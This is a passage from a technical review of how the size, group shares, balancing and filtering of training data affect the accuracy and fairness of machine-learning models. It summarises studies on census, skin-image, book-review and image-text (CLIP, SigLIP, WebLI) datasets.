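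They also ran simulations with budgets of $25 to $500. In classification tasks with the largest budget, their plan's error was about 0.02 above the best possible, compared with more than 0.2 above it for buying equally from every source or matching the target population as closely as possible. This advantage is far larger than in the clinic example. One of the two simulated settings, with prices from 2 cents to $4, was designed to show the method's strengths, and the simulated data satisfied all the method's assumptions. The results show how much planning can matter when prices differ widely, but they do not test whether real sources are interchangeable.

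A larger effective sample does not guarantee equal performance, because some errors have nothing to do with sample size. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information recorded about each person.
- Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship.
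- Variance is the error that comes from which examples happened to be in the training set.

The gap in error between two groups is the absolute value of the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. More examples reduce variance. A more flexible model can reduce bias, but only new information about each person can reduce noise. The differences may have opposite signs, so extra data can widen the gap. If one group has more noise and the other more variance, reducing the variance removes error that was partly offsetting the difference in noise.

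Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their average errors only by using new information or by adding bias or variance. Adding bias or variance makes predictions worse than necessary for some people.

The researchers tested these ideas on Adult, a standard dataset of 32,561 census records, by training a model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. They trained it on samples of increasing size, fitted a curve to each group's errors and extended the curves to estimate the errors with unlimited data. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in false negatives, meaning high earners whom the model classified as low earners, by 40%.

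With most of the dataset used for training, the model still missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The researchers estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would reduce this 6-point gap to about 4 points, though this estimate is uncertain because the figure for women alone has a margin of error of 6.4 points. The gap in false positives (low earners classified as high earners) would stay at about 8 points.

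Other datasets gave different results. When the researchers predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and they estimated that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender might remove the gap entirely. In predictions of deaths in intensive care, Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 70.8%. A curator who looked only at the number of examples would have misjudged which patients had the highest error.

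Before they spend more, curators can use these curves as an inexpensive test by training a model on a quarter, a half and all of their existing data and comparing each group's errors. If a group's error is still falling, more examples will probably help. If it has levelled off, the money may be better spent on recording more about each person, although that makes each example more expensive and can intrude on people's privacy.

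### Sampling from the worst-off group

A curator who collects data in batches can test the model between batches and use the results to decide what to collect next. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) propose repeatedly taking another example from the group with the highest error and updating the model, to make the highest group error as low as possible.

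They prefer minimising the highest error to equalising errors because a curator can equalise errors by making the model worse for the groups it serves well, which philosophers call levelling down. Cai and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a strong enough penalty for inequality makes scores of 1, 1 and 1 preferable to 2, 3 and 4. Minimising the highest error allows a loss for one group only if it helps the worst-off group.

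For simple models such as logistic regression, Abernethy and colleagues proved that the rule approaches the best achievable result. One part of the remaining shortfall is proportional to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of updates, so quadrupling the number of updates halves it. The other part comes from errors in measuring each group's performance and depends mainly on the group with the fewest test examples.

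In experiments on two datasets of about 2,000 records each, the worst-off group's error fell, but the other groups' errors usually rose. A curator can reduce this trade-off by drawing some of the examples from the whole population instead of the worst-off group. The rule also assumes that the labels are accurate. If a dataset uses arrests as a proxy for crimes and the police arrest one group more readily, a model with low error for that group will reproduce the bias.

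The choice of which group to sample can also go wrong, because early results are unreliable. In *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021) found that always choosing the group that currently looked worst often led to the wrong final mix. Their method keeps collecting some examples from every group and gives extra priority to groups whose error is still uncertain. In its basic form, it collects two examples at a time, one for training and one for testing, so half the budget goes on test examples used to decide which group to sample next.

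In one experiment, a model trained to classify faces as male or female was least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the images. Choosing training examples adaptively gave the worst-off group higher accuracy than using equal numbers from each group or the dataset's natural proportions. On the Adult census data, however, the worst-off group was White men, who were already 63% of the sample. Every method reached about 80.5% accuracy for them, close to the most this type of model could achieve even if trained on White men alone. Chen and colleagues estimated more noise in the data for men than for women, which may explain why more data stopped helping.

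In such a case, the simple rule keeps spending money on a group that no longer benefits. Shekhar and colleagues added a check for whether a group's accuracy was still improving. In a simulation with one group whose accuracy soon levelled off, the check raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points and left the worst-off group's accuracy about the same. Cai and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that a curator should consider how fast a group is improving as well as how badly it is doing.

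Adaptive collection also takes time, since each batch has to wait for the results of the last. In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) calculated how the number of examples needed depends on the number of rounds. They consider *k* groups and a class of models with complexity *d*, and first assume that some model in the class makes no errors. A curator who collects everything at once needs a number of examples proportional to *d* × *k*, because any of the groups might be the hard one. With enough rounds, the number is proportional to *d* + *k*. If *d* is 1,000 and there are 25 groups, these figures are 25,000 and 1,025. Three rounds reduce the first figure to about 5,000. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a few well-planned batches may achieve much of the reduction.

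The saving is smaller when some labels are wrong. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) proved in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that the curator then needs enough examples to check the model on every group, unless learning each group separately takes fewer. The number of examples needed for checking is proportional to the number of groups and inversely proportional to the square of the tolerated error, so halving that error quadruples the number. For a model with 80% accuracy, estimating accuracy with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 6,150 test images per group. With 20 groups and GeoDE's price per image, the test images alone would cost about $133,000.

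Groups often overlap, as women and older people do. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a practical method whose data requirement depends on the complexity of the collection of groups, not on their number. But the guarantee limits each group's excess error multiplied by its share of the population, so smaller groups can have larger excess errors. If the limit is 0.001, a group that makes up half the population can have an excess error of at most 0.2 percentage points, while a group that makes up 1% can have up to 10 points.

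## Experiments that change group shares in training data

The budget models depend on assumptions about how fast a model's errors fall as a group gains examples. Researchers can measure this rate by training the same kind of model many times on datasets of equal size but different group shares. Each example added for one group replaces an example from another, so the results show both the gain for the first group and the loss for the second.

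### A formula for each group's error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, ran such experiments on five datasets and proposed a formula for the results. If a dataset has *n* examples, of which *m* come from a particular group, then the model's error on that group is roughly

error ≈ *a*/*m*^*p* + *b*/*n*^*q* + *c*

Only the group's own examples reduce the error in the first term, while examples from any group reduce the error in the second. The constant *c* is the error that remains however much data the curator collects. The exponents *p* and *q* determine how quickly error falls as data is added. For example, if *p* is 0.5, quadrupling the group's own examples halves the first term.

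Data from one group can improve a model's predictions for another, but the same model may also need data from each group. Suppose an extra year of schooling raises income by the same amount in two regions, but one region has higher incomes overall. Data from either region help to estimate the effect of schooling, but estimating a region's baseline income requires data from that region.

One of the five datasets contains pictures of birds, horses, cars and planes, and the model predicts whether the subject travels by air or by land. The groups are animals and vehicles, and the researchers assumed that animals make up 10% of the cases the model will be used on. Their fitted values are *a* = 3.61, *p* = 0.47 and *c* = 0.0011 for animals, and *a* = 2.56, *p* = 0.54 and *c* = 0.0014 for vehicles. The second term is almost zero for both groups, so the calculation can leave it out. With 1,000 animal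 pictures, the predicted error on animals is 3.61/1,000^0.47 + 0.0011, or about 14.2%. The table shows the same calculation for four ways of dividing 10,000 pictures between the two groups.

| Animal pictures | Vehicle pictures | Error on animals | Error on vehicles | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 14.2% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 8.5% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
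| 9,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The representative dataset, in the first row, does not have the lowest average error. Replacing 2,000 vehicle pictures with animal pictures cuts the error on animals by almost 6 points and adds only 0.3 points to the error on vehicles, because the model already has plenty of vehicle pictures. Rolf and colleagues proved that, under their formula, if groups differ only in size, the mix with the lowest average error gives small groups at least their population share, and usually more. When *p* is 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. Estimating a population average is different, because a representative sample gives the most precise estimate for its size.

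In the experiments, the average error barely changed over a wide middle range of mixes, while the errors of individual groups changed considerably. For the animal and vehicle pictures, the average error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the data. Within that range, a curator can favour one group with little effect on the average error, although the other group's error still rises.

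### When other groups' data can substitute

Adding vehicle pictures barely helped the model on animals, but some groups' data are nearly interchangeable. Another of the five datasets contains book reviews, from which a model predicts the reviewer's star rating. With 10,000 reviews each of history and fantasy books, the fitted formula gives an average error of 0.583 stars on history. Another 10,000 history reviews would reduce it to 0.560, and another 10,000 fantasy reviews to 0.561, so there would be little reason to choose history reviews if they cost more.

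Data from one group can also substitute for data from another without the reverse being true. In a collection of skin images, training on images of patients aged 55 and over improved results for younger patients, but the fitted values suggest that images of younger patients had almost no benefit for older ones.

Extra data can make a model worse, which the formula doesn't account for. One of the studies in the skin collection, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of harmless lesions. Rolf and colleagues tested models on images from the other studies. A model trained without SONIC had a 90.5% chance of rating a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, compared with 89.0% for a model trained on all the images.

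Later work on language models measures these effects between particular groups. *ATLAS* (2025) reports 774 training experiments and estimates, for each pair among 38 languages, how far training on text in one helps or hinders a model in the other. A curator short of text in one language could use these estimates to choose another language to substitute. The largest model had 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so the estimates may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

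A curator without such estimates could collect a small pilot sample, fit the formula to it and use the result to plan the rest of the dataset. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with 2,500 reviews from each genre. On average, the planned mix gave a lower error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall error. But the plans varied widely across ten pilot samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for a new dataset of 40,000. This is probably because the genres substitute for each other so well that very different mixes have similar predicted errors.

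### Predicting whether balance will help

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict the benefit of rebalancing without training dozens of models. They used datasets of coloured handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. For each one, they trained a model on a random sample, then continued its training on 11 datasets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They repeated this for several ways of dividing the data into two groups, with nine training runs for each mix.

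The table gives some of their results from experiments in which the later training could change the whole model. Each figure is the estimated change in a group's accuracy as its share rises from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Accuracy here gives equal weight to positive and negative cases.

| Dataset | How the researchers divided it | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
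| Skin lesions | Patient's sex | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | At random | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mentions gender or not | 2.3 |
| Comments | At random | 0.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Patient's gender | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patient | −0.3 |

Including women in the later training made almost no difference to the X-ray model, but leaving out one sex or one source of images made the skin model noticeably worse. The random divisions should have no effect, so any change they produce shows how much could be due to chance.

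The researchers first tested three common explanations for why a group benefits more from extra data: it was scarce in the first round of training, the model was initially bad at it, or positive cases are unusually common or rare in it. None worked on all the datasets, but they did better on some. In the comments data, for example, the benefit was closely correlated with both the model's initial accuracy and the imbalance between toxic and harmless comments.

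Alloula and colleagues propose an explanation based on how the model represents the groups. A model converts each example into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If men and women with the same diagnosis have similar lists, a rule learned from men will also work for women. If frontal and side X-rays have very different lists, the model needs examples of both.

To measure the difference, the researchers took examples with the same correct answer and compared the groups one number at a time. They divided each number's range into 50 intervals, found the share of each group in each interval, added up the differences between the shares and halved the total. They averaged the results over all the numbers to estimate total variation distance, which is 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups that do not overlap. For example, with two intervals, if one group is split 60–40 and the other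 50–50, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1.

They also proved a limit on how much shares can matter. If the distance is at most ε, changing the shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. A distance of 0.05 would allow a change of 10 points, which is larger than most of the effects in the table. The theorem also uses the distance between whole lists, which can be larger than the average over separate numbers. The proof explains why shares should have little effect on accuracy when groups are very similar, but whether the measure is useful in practice depends on the experiments.

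Those results are encouraging but uneven. When the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, the correlation between distance and sensitivity to group shares ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, so distance accounted for between 11% and 86% of the variation in sensitivity. Each correlation is based on few points, only five for the skin data. With two large radiology models that other teams had trained on more than a million images each, the correlations were 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the X-rays by view or type of scanner raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing them by gender or race had little effect, as the distances had predicted.

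The researchers tested whether separation causes the sensitivity by training an X-ray model with a penalty for representing the groups differently. The distance between the groups' representations fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and changing the groups' shares of the training data no longer had an effect. Overall accuracy also fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the penalty is not a substitute for balanced data. The weaker model may also have been less sensitive for reasons other than the reduced separation.

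A curator who already has a model could measure the distance before paying for more data. This requires enough labelled examples from each group, because small samples exaggerate the distance. In the skin data, even random groups were more than 0.25 apart. The result also depends on the categories used, since a model that is insensitive to the shares of white and non-white patients may still be sensitive to the share of a particular ethnic group. A low distance suggests that changing the two groups' shares is unlikely to help, but the model may still be less accurate for one of them.

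Demographic balance can matter more when the task involves faces. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) compares fake-video detectors trained on balanced and unbalanced sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos. In the unbalanced set, 65.3% of the people were male, 39.7% were White and 11.4% were Black. Training on the balanced set improved detection and reduced the gaps between groups. If these detectors were tested on a balanced set, as others in the benchmark were, the average gain in detection might be smaller for a population with the same demographic mix as the unbalanced training set.

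### Balancing image-text data

Most of these experiments concern a single narrow task, but Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, studied balancing in general image-text models like CLIP. They trained more than 150 models on captioned images from WebLI, a large web collection, and wanted to correct the unequal numbers of men and women in the data and the associations between gender and occupation. The images had no labels for either attribute, so they estimated gender and occupation with an image classifier and a search for key words in the captions.

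Their algorithm gives each picture a probability of being kept. It holds these probabilities as close as possible to a common rate while penalizing unequal gender shares and correlations between gender and occupation. Suppose a collection has 600 pictures of men, including 120 doctors, and 400 of women, including 40 doctors. Keeping all the pictures of women, a third of those of male doctors and three-quarters of those of other men leaves 400 pictures of each gender, with 40 doctors in each group. This removes both imbalances by dropping 200 pictures. In the WebLI experiments, the researchers had to drop about 10% of the examples.

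Balancing reduced the models' bias but did not remove it. In one test, the researchers gave a model an occupation, one picture of a man and one of a woman, and recorded which picture it matched to the occupation. For the most skewed occupation in one set of faces, balancing reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 points to 29.9, which means the model chose one gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. The gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 points on a second set of faces and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday scenes.

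The researchers also tried removing correlations between gender and objects such as briefcases and computers, which a model might use as proxies for gender. This made models less likely to favour one gender in pictures that gave no evidence of either. But occupational bias then fell by less, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

Using balanced data for just the last 10% of training corrected most of the general preference for one gender. Occupational associations changed only gradually, in proportion to the time spent on balanced data, so a curator who wants to correct them needs to balance the data from the start.

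On average, balancing improved image classification and worsened retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture or the right picture for a caption. Both effects were statistically significant. The gains could be small. On one set of objects, balancing raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.2%, or to 89.6% when the researchers also balanced the related objects.

Retrieval got worse because most of the pictures the algorithm discarded showed people, not because it treated men and women equally. The number of adults detected in the data fell by about a quarter. Few pictures in the classification tests contain people, but more than 40% of those in a standard retrieval test do. When the researchers dropped pictures of people at random, without balancing anything, they saw the same gain in classification and loss in retrieval. Replacing words such as "female" with "person" in the captions,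 instead of discarding the pictures, largely avoided both.

The loss disappeared when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used SigLIP, a later design, and first removed images that matched their captions poorly. The table compares models trained on 10 billion examples.

| Test | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding captions (COCO) | 86.0% | 87.1% |
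| Finding pictures (COCO) | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| Finding captions (Flickr) | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Finding pictures (Flickr) | 94.3% | 94.9% |

The experiment shows that the loss is avoidable, but it changed the design, the filtering and the amount of training together, so we can't tell which of them removed the loss.

Google trained *SigLIP 2* (2025), its next generation of these models, on data with such biases reduced. A measure of the preference for one gender fell from 35.5 to 7.3 in one large version, but only from 35.6 to 19.4 in a smaller one. The new models also did better than the old ones on most benchmarks, but balancing the data may not be the reason, because the models also differed in other ways.

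### How far scale makes up for imbalance

If a larger dataset made imbalance harmless, curators could scrape more data and ignore group shares. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this with object categories in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* They counted how often each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories appeared in the captions of several web datasets, and compared the counts with the accuracy of 41 published models trained on 12 million to 2.5 billion image-text pairs.

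Category frequency and accuracy were less closely related in models trained on more data. Models trained for the study on random samples of different sizes from one dataset showed the same trend. But even models trained on 2 billion pairs were less accurate on rare categories, on average. Frequency also still mattered for specialised subjects, such as bird and flower species or satellite images.

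A category makes up roughly the same share of random samples of different sizes, so one with 100 pictures in one sample has about 1,000 in a sample ten times as large. The improvement may therefore come from the larger count, as the formula of Rolf and colleagues would predict, rather than from small shares mattering less as datasets grow. A group that hardly appears on the web would gain little from a larger sample.

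Part of CLIP's tolerance of imbalanced data comes from how it is trained. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 categories, so common categories always compete with rare ones. CLIP compares each picture only with the captions in the current batch. A batch of 1,024 pictures from one of the datasets contained only about 600 categories. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to choose from a random subset of categories at each step, it became less biased towards common ones.

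Averages hide large differences among rare categories. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 29 categories appeared fewer than ten times. Across these categories, the accuracy of a model trained on the dataset ranged from 0% to 100%, and it was at least 50% for 12 of them. The researchers' search may have missed some pictures, so a few of these categories may have been more common than the count suggests. The study also concerned objects, and good results on a rare dog breed are weak evidence about a small ethnic group or a minority dialect.

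### Discarding, reweighting and collecting more

A curator with an unbalanced dataset can discard examples of the larger group, give each example of the smaller group more weight in training, or collect more examples of the smaller group. The costs of these options can differ greatly. To make 1,000 animal pictures and 9,000 vehicle pictures count equally, the curator could discard 8,000 vehicle pictures, give each animal picture nine times the weight of a vehicle picture, or collect 8,000 more animal pictures.

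Discarding 8,000 vehicle images costs no money, but the fitted formula predicts that it would narrow the gap only by raising the error on vehicles from 2.0% to 6.3%, while the error on animals would stay at 14.2%. Collecting 8,000 more animal images would reduce the error on animals to 5.1% without affecting the error on vehicles, and would cost $8,640 at GeoDE's price per image.

Reweighting keeps every picture and counts each animal picture nine times as heavily. For a population with equal groups, this gives an effective sample size of 3,600, compared with 2,000 after discarding and 18,000 after collecting. Reweighting wastes less data than discarding, but it adds no new information about animals, and a few unusual pictures can have too much influence. Repeating examples has a similar effect, as with the repeated text in rare languages in a 100-billion-example dataset.

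In experiments by Rolf and colleagues, reweighting helped most when one group was almost absent, but never as much as a well-chosen mix of groups. It had little effect on predictions of income or online course completion, and made predictions of book ratings worse. Adjusting training to reduce the highest group error worked better than simple reweighting on the two image datasets.

A large model that can fit all its training examples perfectly may also reach the same result however those examples are weighted. This is less of a concern when a model trains on billions of examples only a few times each, but Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still chose to discard examples, because earlier studies had found that this tends to work better. The loss of data probably mattered little, because their models trained on a billion examples with or without balancing. After balancing, some examples were used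 twice, which earlier research suggests is almost as good as using new ones.

The cheapest choice therefore depends on whether data or the training budget is scarce. When a web collection holds more data than the curator can afford to train on, discarding some of it does little harm unless the discarded examples are concentrated in a subject the model needs. When each example is expensive, discarding wastes money already spent, and reweighting is a better temporary measure. If the smaller group differs greatly from the others, only collecting more of its data is likely to reduce the model's error on that group substantially. That may place a heavier burden on the group, and Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can lead to surveillance or bypass consent.

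## Experiments that change dataset size and filtering

Curators of web datasets influence who appears in the data by choosing how much material to collect and which filters to apply, but they rarely set each group's share directly. A common filter keeps only pictures with English captions. Models trained on the filtered data do better on the best-known benchmarks, but the filter discards many pictures from places where people write in other languages.

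### Removing the English filter

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this filter on WebLI, the web collection that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced by gender. It compared English-only data, global data in all languages, and the same global data with every caption machine-translated into English. Every model trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, so using more pictures from elsewhere meant using fewer with English captions. The researchers trained three models on each version to estimate the effect of chance.

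The last column of the table compares translated global data with English-only data.

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World landmarks | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% | +5.62 |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% | +1.44 |
| Everyday objects (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% | +1.02 |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% | −2.13 |
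| Finding captions (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% | −5.28 |
| Finding pictures (COCO) | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% | −5.13 |

All the differences in the last column are statistically significant. COCO's pictures, like ImageNet's, are mostly Western, while the landmark test covers 84 countries. In one example, the English-only model misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada. The landmark test has only 1,542 pictures, so a gain of 5.62 points means about 87 more correct answers.

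Without translation, global data barely improved the recognition of household and everyday objects. The possible answers in these tests are in English, and a model that learns from many languages gets less practice in English. Translation made less difference in geolocation, a test that uses only the model's numerical codes for pictures. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the codes of up to 25 pictures from each country, then used it to predict where other pictures came from. On GeoDE, accuracy rose from 23.2% with English-only data to 37.1% with global data and 36.5% with translated global data. GeoDE's object recognition scores rose by only about one point, so a model that gets better at telling countries apart doesn't necessarily get much better at recognising objects.

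Dollar Street also records each household's monthly income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% in homes with more than $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points, so the English filter accounts for about a sixth of the original gap. Poorer households gained more than richer ones. Accuracy rose for homes in Africa and South America and fell for those in North America and Europe.

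Pouget and colleagues repeated the comparison after using a quality filter to remove about 60% of the data. They trained these models on only 1 billion pairs. The models trained on translated global data still scored 2.5 points higher on landmarks, 0.6 points lower on ImageNet, and 3 to 4 points lower on COCO.

### English fine-tuning after global training

Pouget and colleagues trained models on translated global data and then fine-tuned them (continued training them) on English-only data. They also tried the reverse order, and mixing the two datasets throughout training.

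| Training data | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Five parts global, then one part English | 45.9% | 70.3% |
| Five parts English, then one part global | 46.2% | 68.5% |
| Mixed, five parts English to one part global | 46.4% | 70.3% |
| Mixed, equal parts | 48.3% | 69.7% |

Global training followed by English fine-tuning kept about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks, with almost no loss on ImageNet. The equal mixture kept about 4.5 points and lost 0.7 points on ImageNet. Training on English first was a poor choice because the five-to-one mixture did better on both tests. English-only training was hardly a better choice, since it beat that mixture on ImageNet by only 0.1 points, which is less than the margin of error.

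Fine-tuning often needed only 50,000 training steps, less than a twelfth of the roughly 610,000 needed to train a new model on a new mixture. This reduction is available only to someone who already has a model trained on global data. A curator who started with an English-only model would get the worse result in the fourth row. The table covers only landmarks and ImageNet, so it can't show whether English fine-tuning widens the income gap again.

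### From 1 billion to 100 billion examples

Another possible remedy is to keep every language and collect much more data. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs for *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* and drew random samples of 10 billion and 1 billion from them. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by language or quality.

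Every model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats, so a model with the smallest dataset used each example about 100 times. The comparison therefore measures the effect of having more distinct examples, separately from the effect of longer training. The table gives results for the middle of three model sizes.

| Measure | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.5% |
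| Finding captions (COCO) | 50.3% | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| World landmarks | 49.6% | 53.6% | 54.3% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
| Geolocation (Dollar Street) | 36.4% | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| Finding captions in Telugu | 3.9% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
| Preference for the label "male" | 88.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |

Increasing the data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples made no statistically significant difference across the Western-centred tests. In the largest model, ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.7 points, while accuracy in finding COCO captions fell by 0.4. Results on tests of cultural diversity improved significantly, but mostly in geolocation. Averaged over the three model sizes, geolocation accuracy rose by about 3.6 points and the recognition of landmarks and objects by only about 0.5. A curator who wants a model to recognise more of the world's objects would therefore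 gain much less from the extra 90 billion examples than one who wants better geolocation.

Rare languages benefited more. Telugu accounts for 0.036% of the pages, or about 3.6 million in the 10-billion dataset and 36 million in the largest. A curator commissioning captions one at a time is unlikely to get 36 million, so scale can provide coverage of a group that is rare but present online.

Training on more data did not reduce the models' tendency to associate images with "male" over "female". The test compared how strongly models matched random ImageNet pictures to each label. At 100 billion examples, models of all three sizes matched "male" more strongly about 85% to 87% of the time. Associations between gender and occupation did not weaken either. Random samples of any size have similar gender shares, so more data was unlikely to help without rebalancing.

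Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling to 100 billion examples reduces performance disparity. Their figures support this for regions but not clearly for income groups. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

| Model and groups | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, by income | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium, by income | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
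| Large, by income | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| Small, by region | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Medium, by region | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Large, by region | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Increasing the number of examples from 10 billion to 100 billion narrowed the accuracy gap between the richest and poorest households by 0.9 points in two models and widened it by 0.6 in the third. In the large model, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from lower accuracy for the richest households. In the medium model, accuracy fell for both groups. In the other study, removing the English filter narrowed the gap by 5.1 points with no additional training examples. The two studies used different models and training settings, but their results suggest that the choice of pictures matters more for poorer households than the number.

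### The effect of quality filters

Even the largest companies filter web data, because many captions have little to do with their pictures. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture, and kept 5 billion English pairs with high scores. They compared this dataset with 5 billion unfiltered English pairs, so any differences came from the filter rather than size or language.

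The filter reduced the average error on Western-centred tests from 23.2% to 22.1%, but increased the average error on tests of cultural diversity from 49.5% to 55.0%. Geolocation accuracy on Dollar Street fell from 27.5% to 17.2%. One likely reason is that CLIP gives a low score to a picture it fails to recognise, even if the caption is accurate. A later section covers audits of which people such filters remove.

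The same filter appeared to improve two measures of fairness. The preference for "male" fell from 81% to 64%, although it varied between about 61% and 77% at other points in training. The income gap also narrowed, from 32.7 to 30.1 points, but only because accuracy fell for every income group, and fell most for the richest.

Wang and colleagues also trained their own filter on web data and used it to select a dataset of the same size. This filter hurt geolocation performance even more, but it raised accuracy on household objects from 50.6% to 52.9%, with gains in all four income groups. It also increased the preference for "male" to about 86%. Quality filters therefore differ in whom they help, and one cultural test isn't enough to judge them.

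Some of the harm comes from filters that can't assess non-English captions. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compares filtering a web collection down to its best 30% before and after translating every caption into English. Translating first improved the average score over 38 tests by 1.5 points. It improved accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points overall and by 5.5 points for pictures from Africa. This suggests that the ordinary filter discarded useful pictures because their captions weren't in English.

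### Increasing the share of rare languages

A curator can also keep the collection as it is and train on examples in rare languages more often. Wang and colleagues did this for Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Māori, Swahili and Telugu. Together these languages made up 0.8% of the data. The researchers raised each to 1% of the training examples and drew the other 93% from the original mix.

Adjusting the shares raised average accuracy in matching pictures and captions in these languages from 25.0% to 29.9% with the 100-billion dataset, and from 22.9% to 28.0% with the 10-billion dataset. Both gains were larger than the gain from using ten times as much data without the adjustment, which raised accuracy from 22.9% to 25.0%.

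With 100 billion examples, accuracy in the more common languages fell by only 0.3 points, and average error on Western-centred tests rose by 0.7.

The benefit varied between the seven languages. Accuracy in finding captions rose from 20.5% to 34.2% in Swahili but did not change in Hindi. Hindi already made up 0.27% of the data, so its share rose less than fourfold, while Swahili's rose about 22-fold.

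### When worldwide data also helps English

The losses on English tests in *No Filter* need not occur in every model. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained image-text models on web data in more than 300 languages, without translating the captions. They found that worldwide data can improve English results if the model is large enough and trains for longer.

Their data selection method also treats each language separately. It starts with a list of concepts from Wikipedia and, for some languages, the dictionary-like database WordNet, then counts how often each concept appears in captions. It keeps every pair that mentions a rare concept and only some of the pairs that mention common ones. If a concept has 100,000 matches and a limit of 10,000, each match has a one-in-ten chance of being selected.

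A limit that suits English is too high for a language with less data, because common concepts then crowd out rare ones. In a small test model, applying the English limit to every language gave 61.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 67.5% for English-only data. Setting a separate limit for each language raised accuracy to 64.7%, so more than half of the loss came from the selection method rather than from including other languages.

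The main experiments used two larger models. About 44% of the worldwide pairs had English captions, which gives the approximate numbers of English pairs in the table.

| Model and data | Training pairs | English pairs | ImageNet | World landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, English only | 13 billion | 13 billion | 80.4% | 52.8% |
| Larger, worldwide | 13 billion | 5.6 billion | 79.5% | 65.8% |
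| Larger, worldwide | 29 billion | 13 billion | 81.3% | 69.0% |
| Smaller, English only | 13 billion | 13 billion | 79.5% | not given |
| Smaller, worldwide | 29 billion | 13 billion | 78.8% | not given |

With equal amounts of training, the larger model lost 0.9 points on ImageNet and gained 13 on landmarks. Training on 2.3 times as many pairs restored the number of English examples and turned the ImageNet loss into a gain of 0.9 points. The smaller model lost accuracy on ImageNet even with the extra training.

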